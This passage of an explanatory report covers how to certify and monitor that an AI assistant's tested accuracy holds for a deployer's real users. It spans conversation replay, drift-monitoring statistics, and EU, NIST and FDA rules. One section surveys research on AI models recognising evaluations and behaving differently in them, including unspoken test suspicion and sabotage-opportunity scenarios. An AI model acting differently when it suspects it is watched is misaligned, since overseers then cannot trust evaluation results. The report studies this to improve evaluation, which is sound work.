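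These results are useful to an auditor with no other data. They may overstate how well public data works in general, because WildChat consists of conversations with earlier ChatGPT models. The researchers say it is unclear whether WildChat would work as well for other companies' models. It would probably work worse for the retailer, whose customers have quite different conversations.

Coding agents are harder to replay, because a typical run can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and other systems. An unreleased agent with access to live systems could cause the damage that the forecast is meant to prevent. The researchers instead had a language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's employees.

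The simulator had four aids: the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and their responses, and read-only access to network services. GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

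This is strong evidence of realism, although a more capable model or one with access to the real systems might still find a difference. The original run is also less helpful when the new agent takes a different route, which is when a deployer most needs the simulation to be right. When GPT-5.4 continued its own runs in the simulator, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in real use. The study also forecasts GPT-5.5's behaviour as a coding agent but doesn't compare those forecasts with what happened after its release, so forecasts for a new model have been checked only for chat.

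### When a model can tell a test from real use

If a model can tell tests from real use, the two sets of inputs must differ. The OpenAI researchers used GPT-5.2 to classify whether complete trajectories came from evaluations. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of trajectories in every category of traditional evaluation as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. This is a two-sample test with a language model as the classifier. The difference between the two rates is a lower limit on the total variation distance, so that distance is at least about 0.93. At that distance, the total variation bound allows almost any gap in performance.

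The clues were often superficial, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. They are harmless if the model would behave the same way without them. But its behaviour may sometimes depend on them, and then even a tiny difference between the inputs can matter.

Suppose an agent makes errors in 5% of the runs it classifies as tests and 20% of the others. If it classifies 99% of validation runs and 5% of real ones as tests, its error rate is 5.15% in validation and 19.25% in deployment. Whether a run looks like a test is therefore a prediction error modifier with a large effect here. The agent might identify tests by a single detail, such as an order number of 12345 in every test, that a check on embeddings could easily miss.

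Reweighting on this feature would be correct in principle. But runs that don't look like tests make up 1% of validation and 95% of deployment, so each of them would get a weight of 95. With 2,000 validation runs, the effective sample size would be about 22.

Evidence is mixed on whether agents' behaviour depends on recognising a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real situations. All six models succeeded less often in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's true objective or a false one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The agent's belief about what was being tested seems to have mattered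 more than whether it recognised a test.

These evaluations were too pessimistic, whereas people usually worry that evaluations are too optimistic because models behave better when they think someone is testing them. A minimum success rate certified from these evaluations could still hold in deployment, but a certificate stating that deployment inputs matched the validation conditions would be wrong.

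In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrote 371 role-play prompts to look more like real use. Across six models, deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points on average, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13. It isn't clear that this happened because the models were less likely to recognise a test, since the rewriting could also change the task. In one example, a prompt to play an employee spreading rumours about a colleague became a user's request for advice on spreading them. The rewritten prompts also still looked mostly like tests by the study's measure. The results are better evidence that wording affects the answers, which is itself a problem for a certificate based on artificial prompts.

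A deployer can't rule out that a model has recognized a test by checking whether the model says so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) distinguished evaluation prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six open-weight models they studied. But at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that it suspected a test. The internal signal correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with what the model wrote about the same prompt.

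### Separating the task from the environment

A model may suspect a test because of the task it is given or because its surroundings look artificial. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They had a language model summarise the tasks in logs of UK AI Security Institute staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then ran the same tasks in a simulated environment. Models asked which of two runs came from an evaluation did about as well as guessing, and the best scored 62%.

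The institute then used the same environment for scenarios that gave models a chance to sabotage safety research. Although the environment was no longer an obvious clue, models could still tell these scenarios from real use, often citing how sensitive and high-stakes the situation was. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but they acknowledge that the models' ability to recognize the scenarios complicates that result.

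The two causes need different remedies. A deployer can make an artificial environment more realistic. An unusual task is harder to deal with, because a test for rare and dangerous behaviour has to include situations that seldom occur in ordinary use. Souly and colleagues point out that the same tasks would probably raise the same suspicion if they appeared in deployment, so the test could still be representative. The certificate's claim then has to be about behaviour in those situations, with separate evidence of how often they arise.

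*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures recognition across more models and sources. Twelve models judged 746 trajectories from evaluations and real use. Each model's AUROC score is the chance that it rates a random evaluation trajectory as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. These scores are well above chance but much lower than the near-perfect separation in OpenAI's study, so the result depends heavily on which evaluations and real conversations the researchers choose.

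Li and colleagues also found that how test-like a real trajectory seemed depended partly on which model had written it, which is a problem for replayed conversations. Differences between models explained 11.25% of the variation, and all the judges rated trajectories by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Regenerating the last few messages with another model, an extension of OpenAI's technique, didn't remove the effect, even when it replaced nine messages. Earlier replies evidently keep the style of the model that wrote them.

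OpenAI's simulated conversations seemed about as natural as real ones, with all three measures of recognition within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real traffic. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations in that comparison, while in an actual forecast the new model continues a conversation that another model began. The results therefore don't test how the change of style between models affects recognition. That change may be slight between successive GPT-5 models and larger when a retailer replays an old chatbot's log with an assistant from another company.

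### Whether open-ended use has a distribution to match

Mukundan and colleagues make the more basic objection that writing down a probability distribution over conversations gives no reason to think future conversations will follow it. The messages so far don't determine the process that produces the next ones. That process may depend on the user's choices, the model's replies, the interface and the surrounding workflow. They argue that a benchmark average can't serve as a guarantee for the intended use unless someone can justify the assumptions that connect the tested conversations to future ones.

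OpenAI's forecasts are a good test of this objection because few products are as open-ended as ChatGPT. Old prefixes caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold for GPT-5.4, but the forecasts should have failed badly if past conversations were not a dependable guide to future ones. The previous-rate baseline's good performance is further evidence against the objection, since that baseline relies entirely on the future resembling the past. A record of checked forecasts can support an assumption even if nobody can derive it from a theory of how people use chatbots.

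But the record is far from a guarantee. It covers one series of models in one chat product over less than eight months, with blind forecasts for only one release. The researchers caution that it doesn't show deployment simulation is robust to a sudden change in what models can do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the method alongside fixed evaluations, monitoring and adversarial audits, so the company doesn't rely on it alone.

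A certifier can still use the record to decide how much error to allow for. Suppose OpenAI had wanted to certify, for each category, that GPT-5.4's rate was below 100 per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was below that limit in 15 of the 20 categories. Certifying every category with a forecast below the limit would have certified 16, one of them wrongly. That category was sexual content, which had a forecast of 92 and an actual rate of 110. Requiring each forecast to be at most a fifth of the limit would have certified 12 categories, all correctly. Allowing for a 21-fold error, the largest in the study, would have certified only four.

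A deployer launching a new product has no such record, so the objection applies to it much more strongly. The retailer doesn't know how its customers will respond to an assistant they have never used, and a good record for ChatGPT is little evidence of how they will. Mukundan and colleagues allow that a bounded workflow may have a defensible distribution. The retailer could create one for refunds by having customers select from menus whether they bought the item within the refund window, which of five reasons they have for returning it, and which of three conditions it is in. That makes 30 possible cases, so the retailer could test them all and count how often each occurs. The assistant's wording might still affect which options people choose, but it couldn't produce an untested case.

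## Monitoring after deployment and when a certificate lapses

A match between validation and deployment holds for a limited time, because customers, products, refund rules and the assistant itself change after the certifier signs. Seegmiller and Preum tuned one model on WildChat prompts from months 0 to 3 and a counterpart on data up to month 7. In comparisons on prompts from month 7, the first model won 30% and lost 53%. These results measure only relative performance, but they suggest that a certificate should not run for years without new evidence.

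### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose the retailer tests each week's messages for a change at the 5% level. If nothing changes and the weeks are independent, the chance of passing all 52 tests in a year is 0.95^52, or about 7%. The retailer therefore has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, repeated an ordinary test on a rolling window of scores from a language-model judge after every new observation, which Li describes as standard industry practice. This method raised a false alarm on 75% of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another.

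A Bonferroni correction would keep the yearly false alarm rate at 5% by running each weekly test at about the 0.1% level, but it would miss more real changes. Suppose the certified error rate is at most 20%, and staff grade 70 random answers a week. If the error rate rises to 30%, an uncorrected test has about a 54% chance of detecting the change each week, compared with about 12% for a corrected test.

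The correction also requires a fixed number of tests, but a deployer with no end date has to divide the 5% among an unlimited number. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* shows that halving the share given to each successive test leaves so little for later tests that the bound on the error rate stops tightening as data arrive.

### A betting score

An anytime-valid test controls the false alarm rate however often the deployer looks at the result. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that the error rate is at most 20%. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money. Each time staff grade a random answer, the gambler's money is multiplied by

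1 + λ × (loss − 0.20),

where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 0.5, a wrong answer multiplies the money by 1.4 and a right one by 0.9. If exactly 20% of answers are wrong, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. A score with this property is a martingale. If fewer answers are wrong, the gambler expects to lose.

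*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of score and explains Ville's inequality, the result that makes it useful. If a score starts at 1, can't go below zero and has no expected gain, its chance of ever reaching c is at most 1/c. The retailer can therefore check the score after every verdict and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

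After 100 verdicts with 20 wrong answers, the score is about 0.18. With 30 wrong answers, it is about 15, and at that error rate it passes 20 after about 110 verdicts. The gambler can change λ between bets, as long as each bet depends only on earlier verdicts.

The score is slow to show a rise in errors after a long period of good performance. After 300 verdicts at the forecast error rate of 15.2%, it would be about 0.00001. If the error rate then rose to 30%, the score would need about 420 more verdicts to get back to 1. Tests of the average error since launch have a similar problem. If the error rate is 15% for 300 days and 30% after that, the average doesn't pass 20% for another 150 days.

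Change-point methods fix this by starting a new bet of 1 unit at every verdict. The Shiryaev–Roberts version adds up all the bets, so each new score is (1 + old score) × multiplier. The average number of verdicts before a false alarm, called the average run length, is then guaranteed to be at least the alarm threshold. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the detection delay. With a threshold of 5,000 and ten verdicts a day, false alarms would be at least 500 days apart on average, and a bet that starts when the error rate rises to 30% would take about 310 verdicts, or a month, to reach the threshold by itself.

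### Inputs, proxies and human labels

The retailer could monitor its inputs, a proxy for error such as an automated judge, or a small stream of human verdicts. Suppose it receives 1,000 messages a day and staff grade a random 1% of the answers. The table gives the approximate delay before a bet raises an alarm at 20, assuming the bet starts when the change does and is sized for that change. The judge is the "fair" one from the earlier table, which passes 97% of correct answers and fails 60% of wrong ones.

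| Monitored | Change | Cases needed | Messages answered before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of every message | Non-English share rises from 30% to 40% | 130 | 130 |
| Judge's verdict on every answer | Error rate rises to 30%, above the 20% limit | 250 | 250 |
| Staff verdicts on 1% of answers | Error rate rises to 30%, above the 20% limit | 110 | 11,000 |

The automatic monitors would raise an alarm within hours, while the staff verdicts would take 11 days to raise one. By then the assistant would have given about 3,300 wrong answers, 1,100 more than the certificate allows. A busier retailer that also graded 1% would get its alarm sooner, but after the same number of messages.

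Monitoring inputs can detect covariate shift but not conditional shift. The language monitor would also miss any change it doesn't measure, and for free text nobody knows in advance what to measure. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns what to measure as it runs. Before each new text arrives, the monitor uses earlier texts to guess what may have changed, and bets that the new text will show more of that change than a small calibration set does. The false alarm guarantee becomes exact only in the limit of a large calibration set, though 30 examples were enough in the experiments.

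Researchers tested a monitoring method on notes that an AI scribe drafted for rheumatologists, together with the doctors' edits, from the 60 days on either side of a known model update. Monitors that learned what to look for detected the change substantially faster than those with a fixed measure. But the update had made the drafts more concise, and many of the doctors said this improved them. An alarm of this kind shows that something changed, but people still have to find out whether the change was harmful.

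Prinster and colleagues try to separate harmless changes in the mix of cases from harmful ones. Their monitor needs the true outcome of each case because it ranks the size of the model's error on a new case among its errors on earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so a gambler can't profit by betting that large errors will become more common. The weighted version counts each earlier case by its importance weight, so a change in the mix alone shouldn't produce a profit either.

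A separate monitor tracks only the inputs. If it alone raises an alarm, reweighting has probably corrected for the new mix. If only the weighted monitor raises one, the likely cause is conditional shift. If both do, the mix may have changed too much for reweighting to correct. This diagnosis depends on the estimated weights and could easily be wrong when both kinds of shift occur. On three datasets with conditional shift, the weighted monitor needed an average of 116 to 190 labelled cases to raise an alarm, compared with 537 to 803 for the method in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model*. If 1% of traffic were labelled, more than 11,000 cases would pass before even the weighted monitor raised an alarm.

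### How far a proxy can replace labels

Monitoring a proxy for error is more relevant than monitoring raw inputs, but it detects only the errors that the proxy captures. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, trained a second model to predict where the main model would make large errors, then monitored how often it predicted them. They tested this on models that predict income from US census data, applying the models to other states and later years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after the shift began. Fewer than 2% of its alarms were false.

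Amoukou and colleagues guarantee only a limit on false alarms, and that limit holds only if correct predictions that the second model wrongly flags do not become more common in deployment. For a certificate, a missed failure is usually worse than a false alarm. Like any monitor that uses only the inputs, the second model also misses conditional shift.

A language-model judge also examines the answers, but its scores can shift when its model or instructions change. In one of Li's experiments, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge raised some average scores by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, giving the same judge model stricter instructions lowered most of the average scores. In a live system, that drop would look like a decline in the product's quality.

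Li's remedy is a fixed set of "anchor" answers that people have already graded. The current judge regrades one of them at regular intervals, and a betting score tracks the gap between its grades and the human ones. Because the anchors never change, only a change in the judge can move that gap. If the anchor alarm comes before the main alarm, or soon after it, the method attributes the main alarm to a change in the judge.

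With 200 anchors and a regrade after every fifth item, the method detected the model swap in all 60 runs on one dataset, after a median of 498 items. With 50 anchors and a regrade after every twentieth item, it detected the swap in only 7% of runs. When the stricter instructions were the problem, the method correctly attributed the problem to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on that dataset and in every run on a second dataset.

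Anchors can't detect that a judge is out of date. If the refund window changed and the judge wasn't updated, its grades on the anchors would still match the old human grades, so neither score would change.

Of the three signals, only human verdicts on a random sample reflect every kind of shift in the error rate. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use prediction-powered inference with a judge to get more information from them. In their language-model test, the system answered 16 questions per step, one of which had a human label, and the questions became harder at step 200. The average error since launch passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with human labels alone and at about step 500 with the judge added.

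The judge therefore saved about 480 questions, but the system had still answered about 4,800 since the questions became harder. The test also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter test would have been slower. In an experiment on images, a monitor without labels never raised an alarm, but both monitors with labels did.

Small changes take much longer to detect. If the retailer's error rate rose to 25% instead of 30%, the bet would need about 400 verdicts, or 40,000 messages. Priye and colleagues similarly found that their monitor usually missed a small conditional shift.

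An overall average can also hide a large change in one category. In the earlier example of the 14-day refund window, billing accuracy falls to 80% but the retailer's overall error rate rises only to 18.4%, so a monitor with a 20% limit would probably never raise an alarm. Suppose the retailer also runs a separate bet for each of its four categories, sets an 8% limit for billing, and raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 80 to allow for the four bets. The billing bet would then need about 61 verdicts to raise an alarm, which would take about a month because staff grade only two billing answers a day. Li similarly found that when quality declined mildly in a single topic, a pooled monitor never detected it, but separate monitors for each topic could.

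### Events that end a certificate without a test

The retailer knows on the first day that it has changed its refund policy, so it has no reason to wait a month for an alarm. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists prompts, users, retrieved documents, tools, the model and its refusal policy among the things that can change after launch. A certificate that assumed no such change should lapse as soon as the deployer knows of one. Some of the old evidence may still be useful for a new certificate.

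| Event | Why the old result may no longer hold | Cheapest useful new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The same prompt can get a different answer | Rerun the validation prompts and grade the answers |
| New system prompt | Answers change, and so do customers' replies to them | Rerun the prompts, and pilot whole conversations |
| New tool or document source | The model works from information that validation lacked | Rerun the prompts with the new tool or documents |
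| New language | Validation may have no prompts in it | Grade messages in that language, or exclude it |
| New user group | The group may differ in traits that nobody records | Grade a random sample of the group's messages |
| New labelling standard | "Correct" has a different meaning | Regrade saved answers |

This rule is strict, and vendors update their products often. Correcting a typo in a system prompt will rarely matter, but the deployer can't easily tell which edits are harmless. Rerunning 2,000 saved prompts also takes little effort compared with grading the answers. If nearly all the answers are the same as before, staff only need to grade the ones that changed.

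The deployer may not hear about every change. Zhou and colleagues note that updates to AI scribes are often unannounced. A retailer can borrow Li's idea and send the assistant the same fixed prompts every day. Customers can't affect those results, so a lasting change in them points to a change in the model, its settings, tools or documents. The retailer should compare many answers at once, because a language model's answers to the same prompt can vary by chance.

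### Relabelling, narrowing or withdrawing

Xie suggests that an alarm could trigger recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature. Xie adds that old guarantees may need to be suspended and rebuilt. The right response depends on which monitor raised the alarm and how much harm an error would cause.

The certificate can stand while staff collect labels after an alarm from the inputs or a judge, because such an alarm doesn't show that the error rate has passed the limit. For a refund assistant, staff could grade 200 fresh answers while the service keeps running. If 60 were wrong, the error rate would be between about 24% and 36%, clearly above the limit. At five minutes per answer, the grading would take about 17 hours.

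An alarm from a random sample of human verdicts is direct evidence against the certificate's claim. The deployer should suspend the certificate at once, then grade a fresh sample to check whether the alarm was false. Suspending the certificate doesn't always require stopping the service. A retailer could keep the service running and have staff check refund answers for a few days, but an assistant that gives medication advice should probably stop until the cause is known.

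Narrowing the scope makes sense when the errors are concentrated in one identifiable group of inputs, such as messages in Polish, and the deployer can reliably send those elsewhere. The retailer then needs fresh verdicts on the remaining messages, because the verdicts that revealed the problem can't also prove that the rest is sound. If it drops whichever category did worst in a sample, the others will tend to look better than they are, partly by luck.

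A certificate should also lapse if nobody renews it, because a monitor with few labels may stay below its threshold while the system fails. To renew it, the retailer can run the opposite bet, against the claim that the error rate is 20% or more. Each right answer multiplies this score by 1.06 and each wrong one by 0.76. At a steady error rate of 15.2%, the score would reach 20 after about 390 verdicts, or 39 days at ten a day, so renewing every three months would usually be feasible. At 19%, even a bet sized for that rate would need about 9,500 verdicts, or two and a half years.

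## What a certificate would state, and what rules ask of deployers

A three-month renewal period would be far stricter than current law. Under the EU's AI Act, independent assessors called notified bodies issue certificates to the providers (roughly, the developers) of some high-risk systems. *Article 44*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets these certificates last up to five years for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and up to four years for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as remote biometric identification. A notified body can restrict, suspend or withdraw a certificate if the system no longer meets the Act's requirements. But the certificate doesn't cover how well the system works for a particular deployer's users, so any duty on the retailer to show a match would have to come from another part of the Act.

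### The EU AI Act

*Article 10*, in the same edition, requires providers of high-risk systems to use training, validation and testing data that are "relevant, sufficiently representative" and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties" and take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use. This requirement is closest to the equal-inputs sense of a match, though "sufficiently" makes it less strict. The article specifies no test, margin or sample size.

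The comparison is also with an intended purpose that the provider defines, not with any particular deployer's inputs. If the stated purpose were customer support for retailers in general, a validation set with 5% non-English prompts might well be representative, but it would still mislead a retailer whose prompts are 30% non-English. The article does require providers to formulate their assumptions about what the data measure and represent, and to identify gaps in the data. A selection diagram would be one way to do both.

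Under *Article 42*, the law presumes that a system meets the requirement about setting if its training and test data reflect the specific setting in which people will use it. The law does not define "reflecting", so a provider and a regulator could still disagree about whether 100 non-English prompts are enough.

*Article 26* requires deployers, to the extent that they control the input data, to ensure that the data are "relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the intended purpose". A deployer could apparently comply without ever seeing the validation data, because the standard is again the intended purpose. An employer that chooses which records to feed into a screening tool controls its inputs, but a company whose customers can type anything mostly does not. The duty therefore seems weakest for free text, where it is hardest to show that inputs match the validation conditions.

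Other parts of Article 26 would help a certifier more. Deployers must monitor the system using the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. A deployer needs these logs to estimate q(x), though the article doesn't require anyone to compare them with the validation data.

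None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One stated reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late.

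The Omnibus also clarifies an exemption that matters a great deal for matching. If at least one unit of a system lawfully reached the market before the relevant date, later units of the same type and model are exempt until the design changes significantly. A provider could apparently launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it in 2030 to employers whose applicants look nothing like the test data, without taking on these duties, because a new population isn't a new design. (Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

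Guidance could still quantify "sufficiently representative". The Omnibus calls for Commission guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and on Article 26. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems count as high-risk, with guidance on compliance to follow. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) outlines the European data standard that Davenport's working group was drafting in June 2025. The outline had sections on dataset governance, annotation, maintenance and the independence of test data, but no section title mentioned representativeness. It is well over a year old, and the final standard may be more specific.

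A support assistant that answers questions about orders is probably not high-risk under the Act, so the retailer would have these duties only if it used the same model for something high-risk, such as screening job applicants.

### NIST's voluntary guidance

In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST recommends realistic test sets that are "representative of conditions of expected use". In the companion playbook, NIST suggests measuring a system before deployment in conditions similar to those expected, documenting how the test setting differs from the real one, and defining the limits within which the system is valid. If someone tries to use the system outside those limits, the organisation should log the inputs and the configuration, and might also ask for human review or warn downstream users. The framework uses the equal-inputs sense of a match, while the playbook adds the tested-range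 sense and a procedure for inputs that fall outside the range.

The playbook recommends "hypothesis testing or human domain expertise" for measuring how far new inputs differ from test data, but it doesn't specify a test. An ordinary hypothesis test of whether the two sets of inputs have the same distribution is easiest to pass with a short log, because a small sample is less likely to reveal a difference. The playbook also leaves organisations to decide and record how much distributional shift or drift from baseline performance is acceptable. That's reasonable in guidance for every kind of AI, but an organisation that sets this margin after seeing the data can choose one its system already meets.

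NIST's more recent drafts also leave these choices to the organisation. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for building assessments around an organisation's own objectives. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST acknowledges that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation are "only beginning to emerge". In July 2026 it released draft templates for public documentation of AI systems, which might be a natural place for some of a certificate's fields.

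*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers trials that randomly give some people access to an AI system, sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims. It also recommends that each study state the population, task, organisational context and AI implementation to which its findings apply, and what further evidence would be needed to extend them. A certificate could usefully list that further evidence, so that the next deployer knows what to collect.

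### Medicine, driving and aviation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a medical device for a stated use and patient population, relying mainly on the manufacturer's evidence. It doesn't test the device at each hospital that buys it, so local validation is largely up to the hospital. To validate a device locally, a hospital runs it on its own patients and compares the output with its clinicians' findings. This tests performance directly, as the retailer does when it grades its own answers, and doesn't depend on the hospital's inputs matching those in the manufacturer's validation.

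Mukundan and colleagues use an example to show why the local step matters. Researchers showed that an AI system could detect a diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs with high sensitivity and specificity, judged against ophthalmologists' gradings. That is good evidence for the detection task, but a clinic that wants to use the system to decide whom to refer still needs to check its own image quality, patients and workflow. Mukundan and colleagues also cite a study of pneumonia detection in which performance varied between hospitals and models could exploit hospital-specific information.

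The FDA can also authorise a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make to a model and describes how it will test each one. The acceptance criteria are in the plan, so they vary by device. A certificate for a support assistant could similarly list small changes that won't invalidate it, as long as the assistant passes a specified rerun of the validation prompts.

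Developers of automated vehicles use the term operational design domain (ODD) for the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to operate, such as road types, speeds, weather and times of day. Aviation regulators have adopted the term for machine-learning components. Checking inputs against an ODD is a tested-range match, and the concept doesn't include a standard test, margin or sample size.

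As with any coverage check, how often each condition occurs still matters. Suppose a driving system needs human help once per 10,000 km in dry weather and ten times as often in rain, and its ODD includes both. In a city where 5% of driving is in rain, it needs help about 1.5 times per 10,000 km. In a city where 40% is in rain, it needs help 4.6 times, about three times as often, even though both cities are inside the ODD.

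An ODD has a large advantage over a statement about averages because a vehicle can detect rain or the end of a motorway and hand over control. Free text has no equivalent of a rain sensor. The closest is a router, a classifier that sends each incoming message to either the assistant or staff.

### What the fields are for

None of these rules includes a form that a deployer could use to certify a result for its own users. Most of the fields such a form needs follow from the ways earlier forecasts went wrong, but a few need more explanation.

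A certificate has to name its metric because different metrics can make the same system look safe or unsafe. Mukundan and colleagues describe an evaluation of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency-department visits. Hallucinations appeared in 42% of the summaries and clinically relevant omissions in 47%, but reviewers rated the average potential harm as low. A certificate could accurately report either the error rates or the low average harm.

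The system field needs more than a model name. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that any claim about alignment should state the level of its evidence: the model itself, its responses to fixed inputs, its interaction with users, or its behaviour in a real workflow. When the retailer's staff grade first answers to logged messages, they get response-level evidence, even with the real system prompt and help pages. This doesn't show whether customers understand the answers or act on them. A model's results when tested alone can differ greatly from its results with users. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study of 1,298 people in which participants helped by a language model identified medical conditions less accurately than those using their usual resources, although the models did well when tested alone.

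Without labels, the missing arrows in the diagram field represent assumptions about how the developer's users compare with the retailer's. A random labelled sample held by the deployer already reflects those differences, so the missing arrows then represent only the assumption that nothing affecting correctness will change between the sample and the expiry date.

### The support assistant's certificate

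Suppose the retailer pins the model, writes its own system prompt and loads its own help pages. On 20 August it fixes its margins, allowing accuracy across all messages to differ by up to two points in either direction and accuracy in any one category to fall by up to five points. It then takes a random sample of 300 opening messages in each category from its log for September to November, runs the assistant on them, and has staff grade the answers under its own policies. Grading all 1,200 answers takes 100 hours at five minutes each.

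For each category, the largest plausible drop from validation is

observed drop + 2.24 × √( a_P(1 − a_P)/n_P + a_Q(1 − a_Q)/n_Q ),

where a is the accuracy and n the number of graded answers in each population. The multiplier is 2.24 and not the usual one-sided 1.645 because the retailer divides its 5% risk of a false certificate among four categories. Without this, it could test all four and certify whichever one got lucky.

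| Kind of message | Accuracy in validation | Correct out of 300 | Observed drop | Largest plausible drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 96% | 243 (81%) | 15.0 points | 20.3 points |
| Technical | 92% | 275 (91.7%) | 0.3 points | 4.7 points |
| Complaints | 85% | 252 (84%) | 1.0 point | 7.6 points |
| Non-English | 70% | 186 (62%) | 8.0 points | 20.0 points |

These invented results give the retailer two possible certificates to fill in, one for all messages and one for English technical questions only.

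| Field | All messages | English technical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and metric | Share of first answers that staff judge correct, compared with 91.9% in validation | The same share, compared with 92% in validation |
| Margin, fixed 20 August | 2 points either way | A fall of at most 5 points |
| Population | All opening messages, September to November 2026 | Those that the router labels English technical, same months |
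| System | Pinned model and settings; dated system prompt, help pages and tools | The same, plus the router's version |
| Assumed diagram | For the forecast: only the mix of categories differs from validation | Nothing affecting correctness changes before expiry |
| Measured features | Category | Category |
| Weights | Largest is 6; effective sample size 817 | None |
| Forecast from validation | 84.8% (81.9% to 87.7%) | 92% (89.8% to 94.2%) |
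| Sensitivity | To meet the margin, the odds of a correct answer would have to be 65% higher than in validation | A 39% fall in those odds after the sample would bring accuracy down to 87% |
| Labelled sample | 1,200 answers, weighted by category: 79.1% (76.8% to 81.4%) | 300 answers: 91.7%, a fall of at most 4.7 points |
| Exclusions | None | Other categories, messages with photographs, later replies |
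| Expiry | Not applicable | 28 February 2027, or any change to the system or refund rules |
| Verdict | Refuse | Certify |

The forecast of 84.8% was low enough to refuse the certificate for all messages, and grading showed that even this was 5.7 points too high. Billing messages account for 3.0 of those points and non-English messages for 2.4. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, so conditional transportability has failed. The retailer would probably find that the 14-day refund window caused the billing errors and that many of the other errors came from messages in Polish.

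The four categories need different next steps. Billing answers have clearly got worse, so grading more of them would waste time until the retailer fixes them. If it corrects its help pages and grades 300 new billing answers to the same standard, at least 283 must be correct to certify that category too. Half of its messages would then be in a certified category.

The model may be accurate enough on complaints, but 300 verdicts are too few to establish that. The retailer would need about 1,750 verdicts, even if accuracy on complaints exactly matched accuracy in validation.

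Grading more non-English messages would not let the retailer show a match unless accuracy turned out well above the validation figure. The developer measured that figure, 70%, on only 100 prompts, so at this level of strictness its uncertainty alone is about ten points, twice the margin. Either the developer has to test more non-English prompts, or the retailer has to certify a minimum accuracy instead of a match. On these results that minimum would be about 55%, which would be too low to reassure most customers.

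The technical certificate covers 30% of messages, and only if the router works. Staff therefore have to sample from the messages the router labels technical, not those a careful reader would. If the router lets some complaints through, the sample includes them and the measured accuracy reflects the mistake. The developer has to apply the same router to its own 600 prompts, or the 92% and the 91.7% describe different kinds of message.

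The 300 technical verdicts also show, without any of the developer's data, that at least 87% of those answers are correct, which is about as strong as the claim of a match. Once a deployer has graded enough of its own answers, the comparison with validation mostly helps it diagnose problems, such as the one in billing, and decide how far to trust the developer's figures next time.

### Who could sign

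The developer can vouch for the model version, the validation results, and how it collected and graded the prompts. The retailer can vouch for its log, its sampling, its staff's verdicts and its own policies. Neither can honestly sign the whole certificate, because each would be vouching for data it hasn't seen. Mukundan and colleagues divide responsibility similarly, with providers supplying evidence of capabilities and known limitations, deployers justifying the use in their own setting, and a designated assessor examining whether the evidence supports the claimed use.

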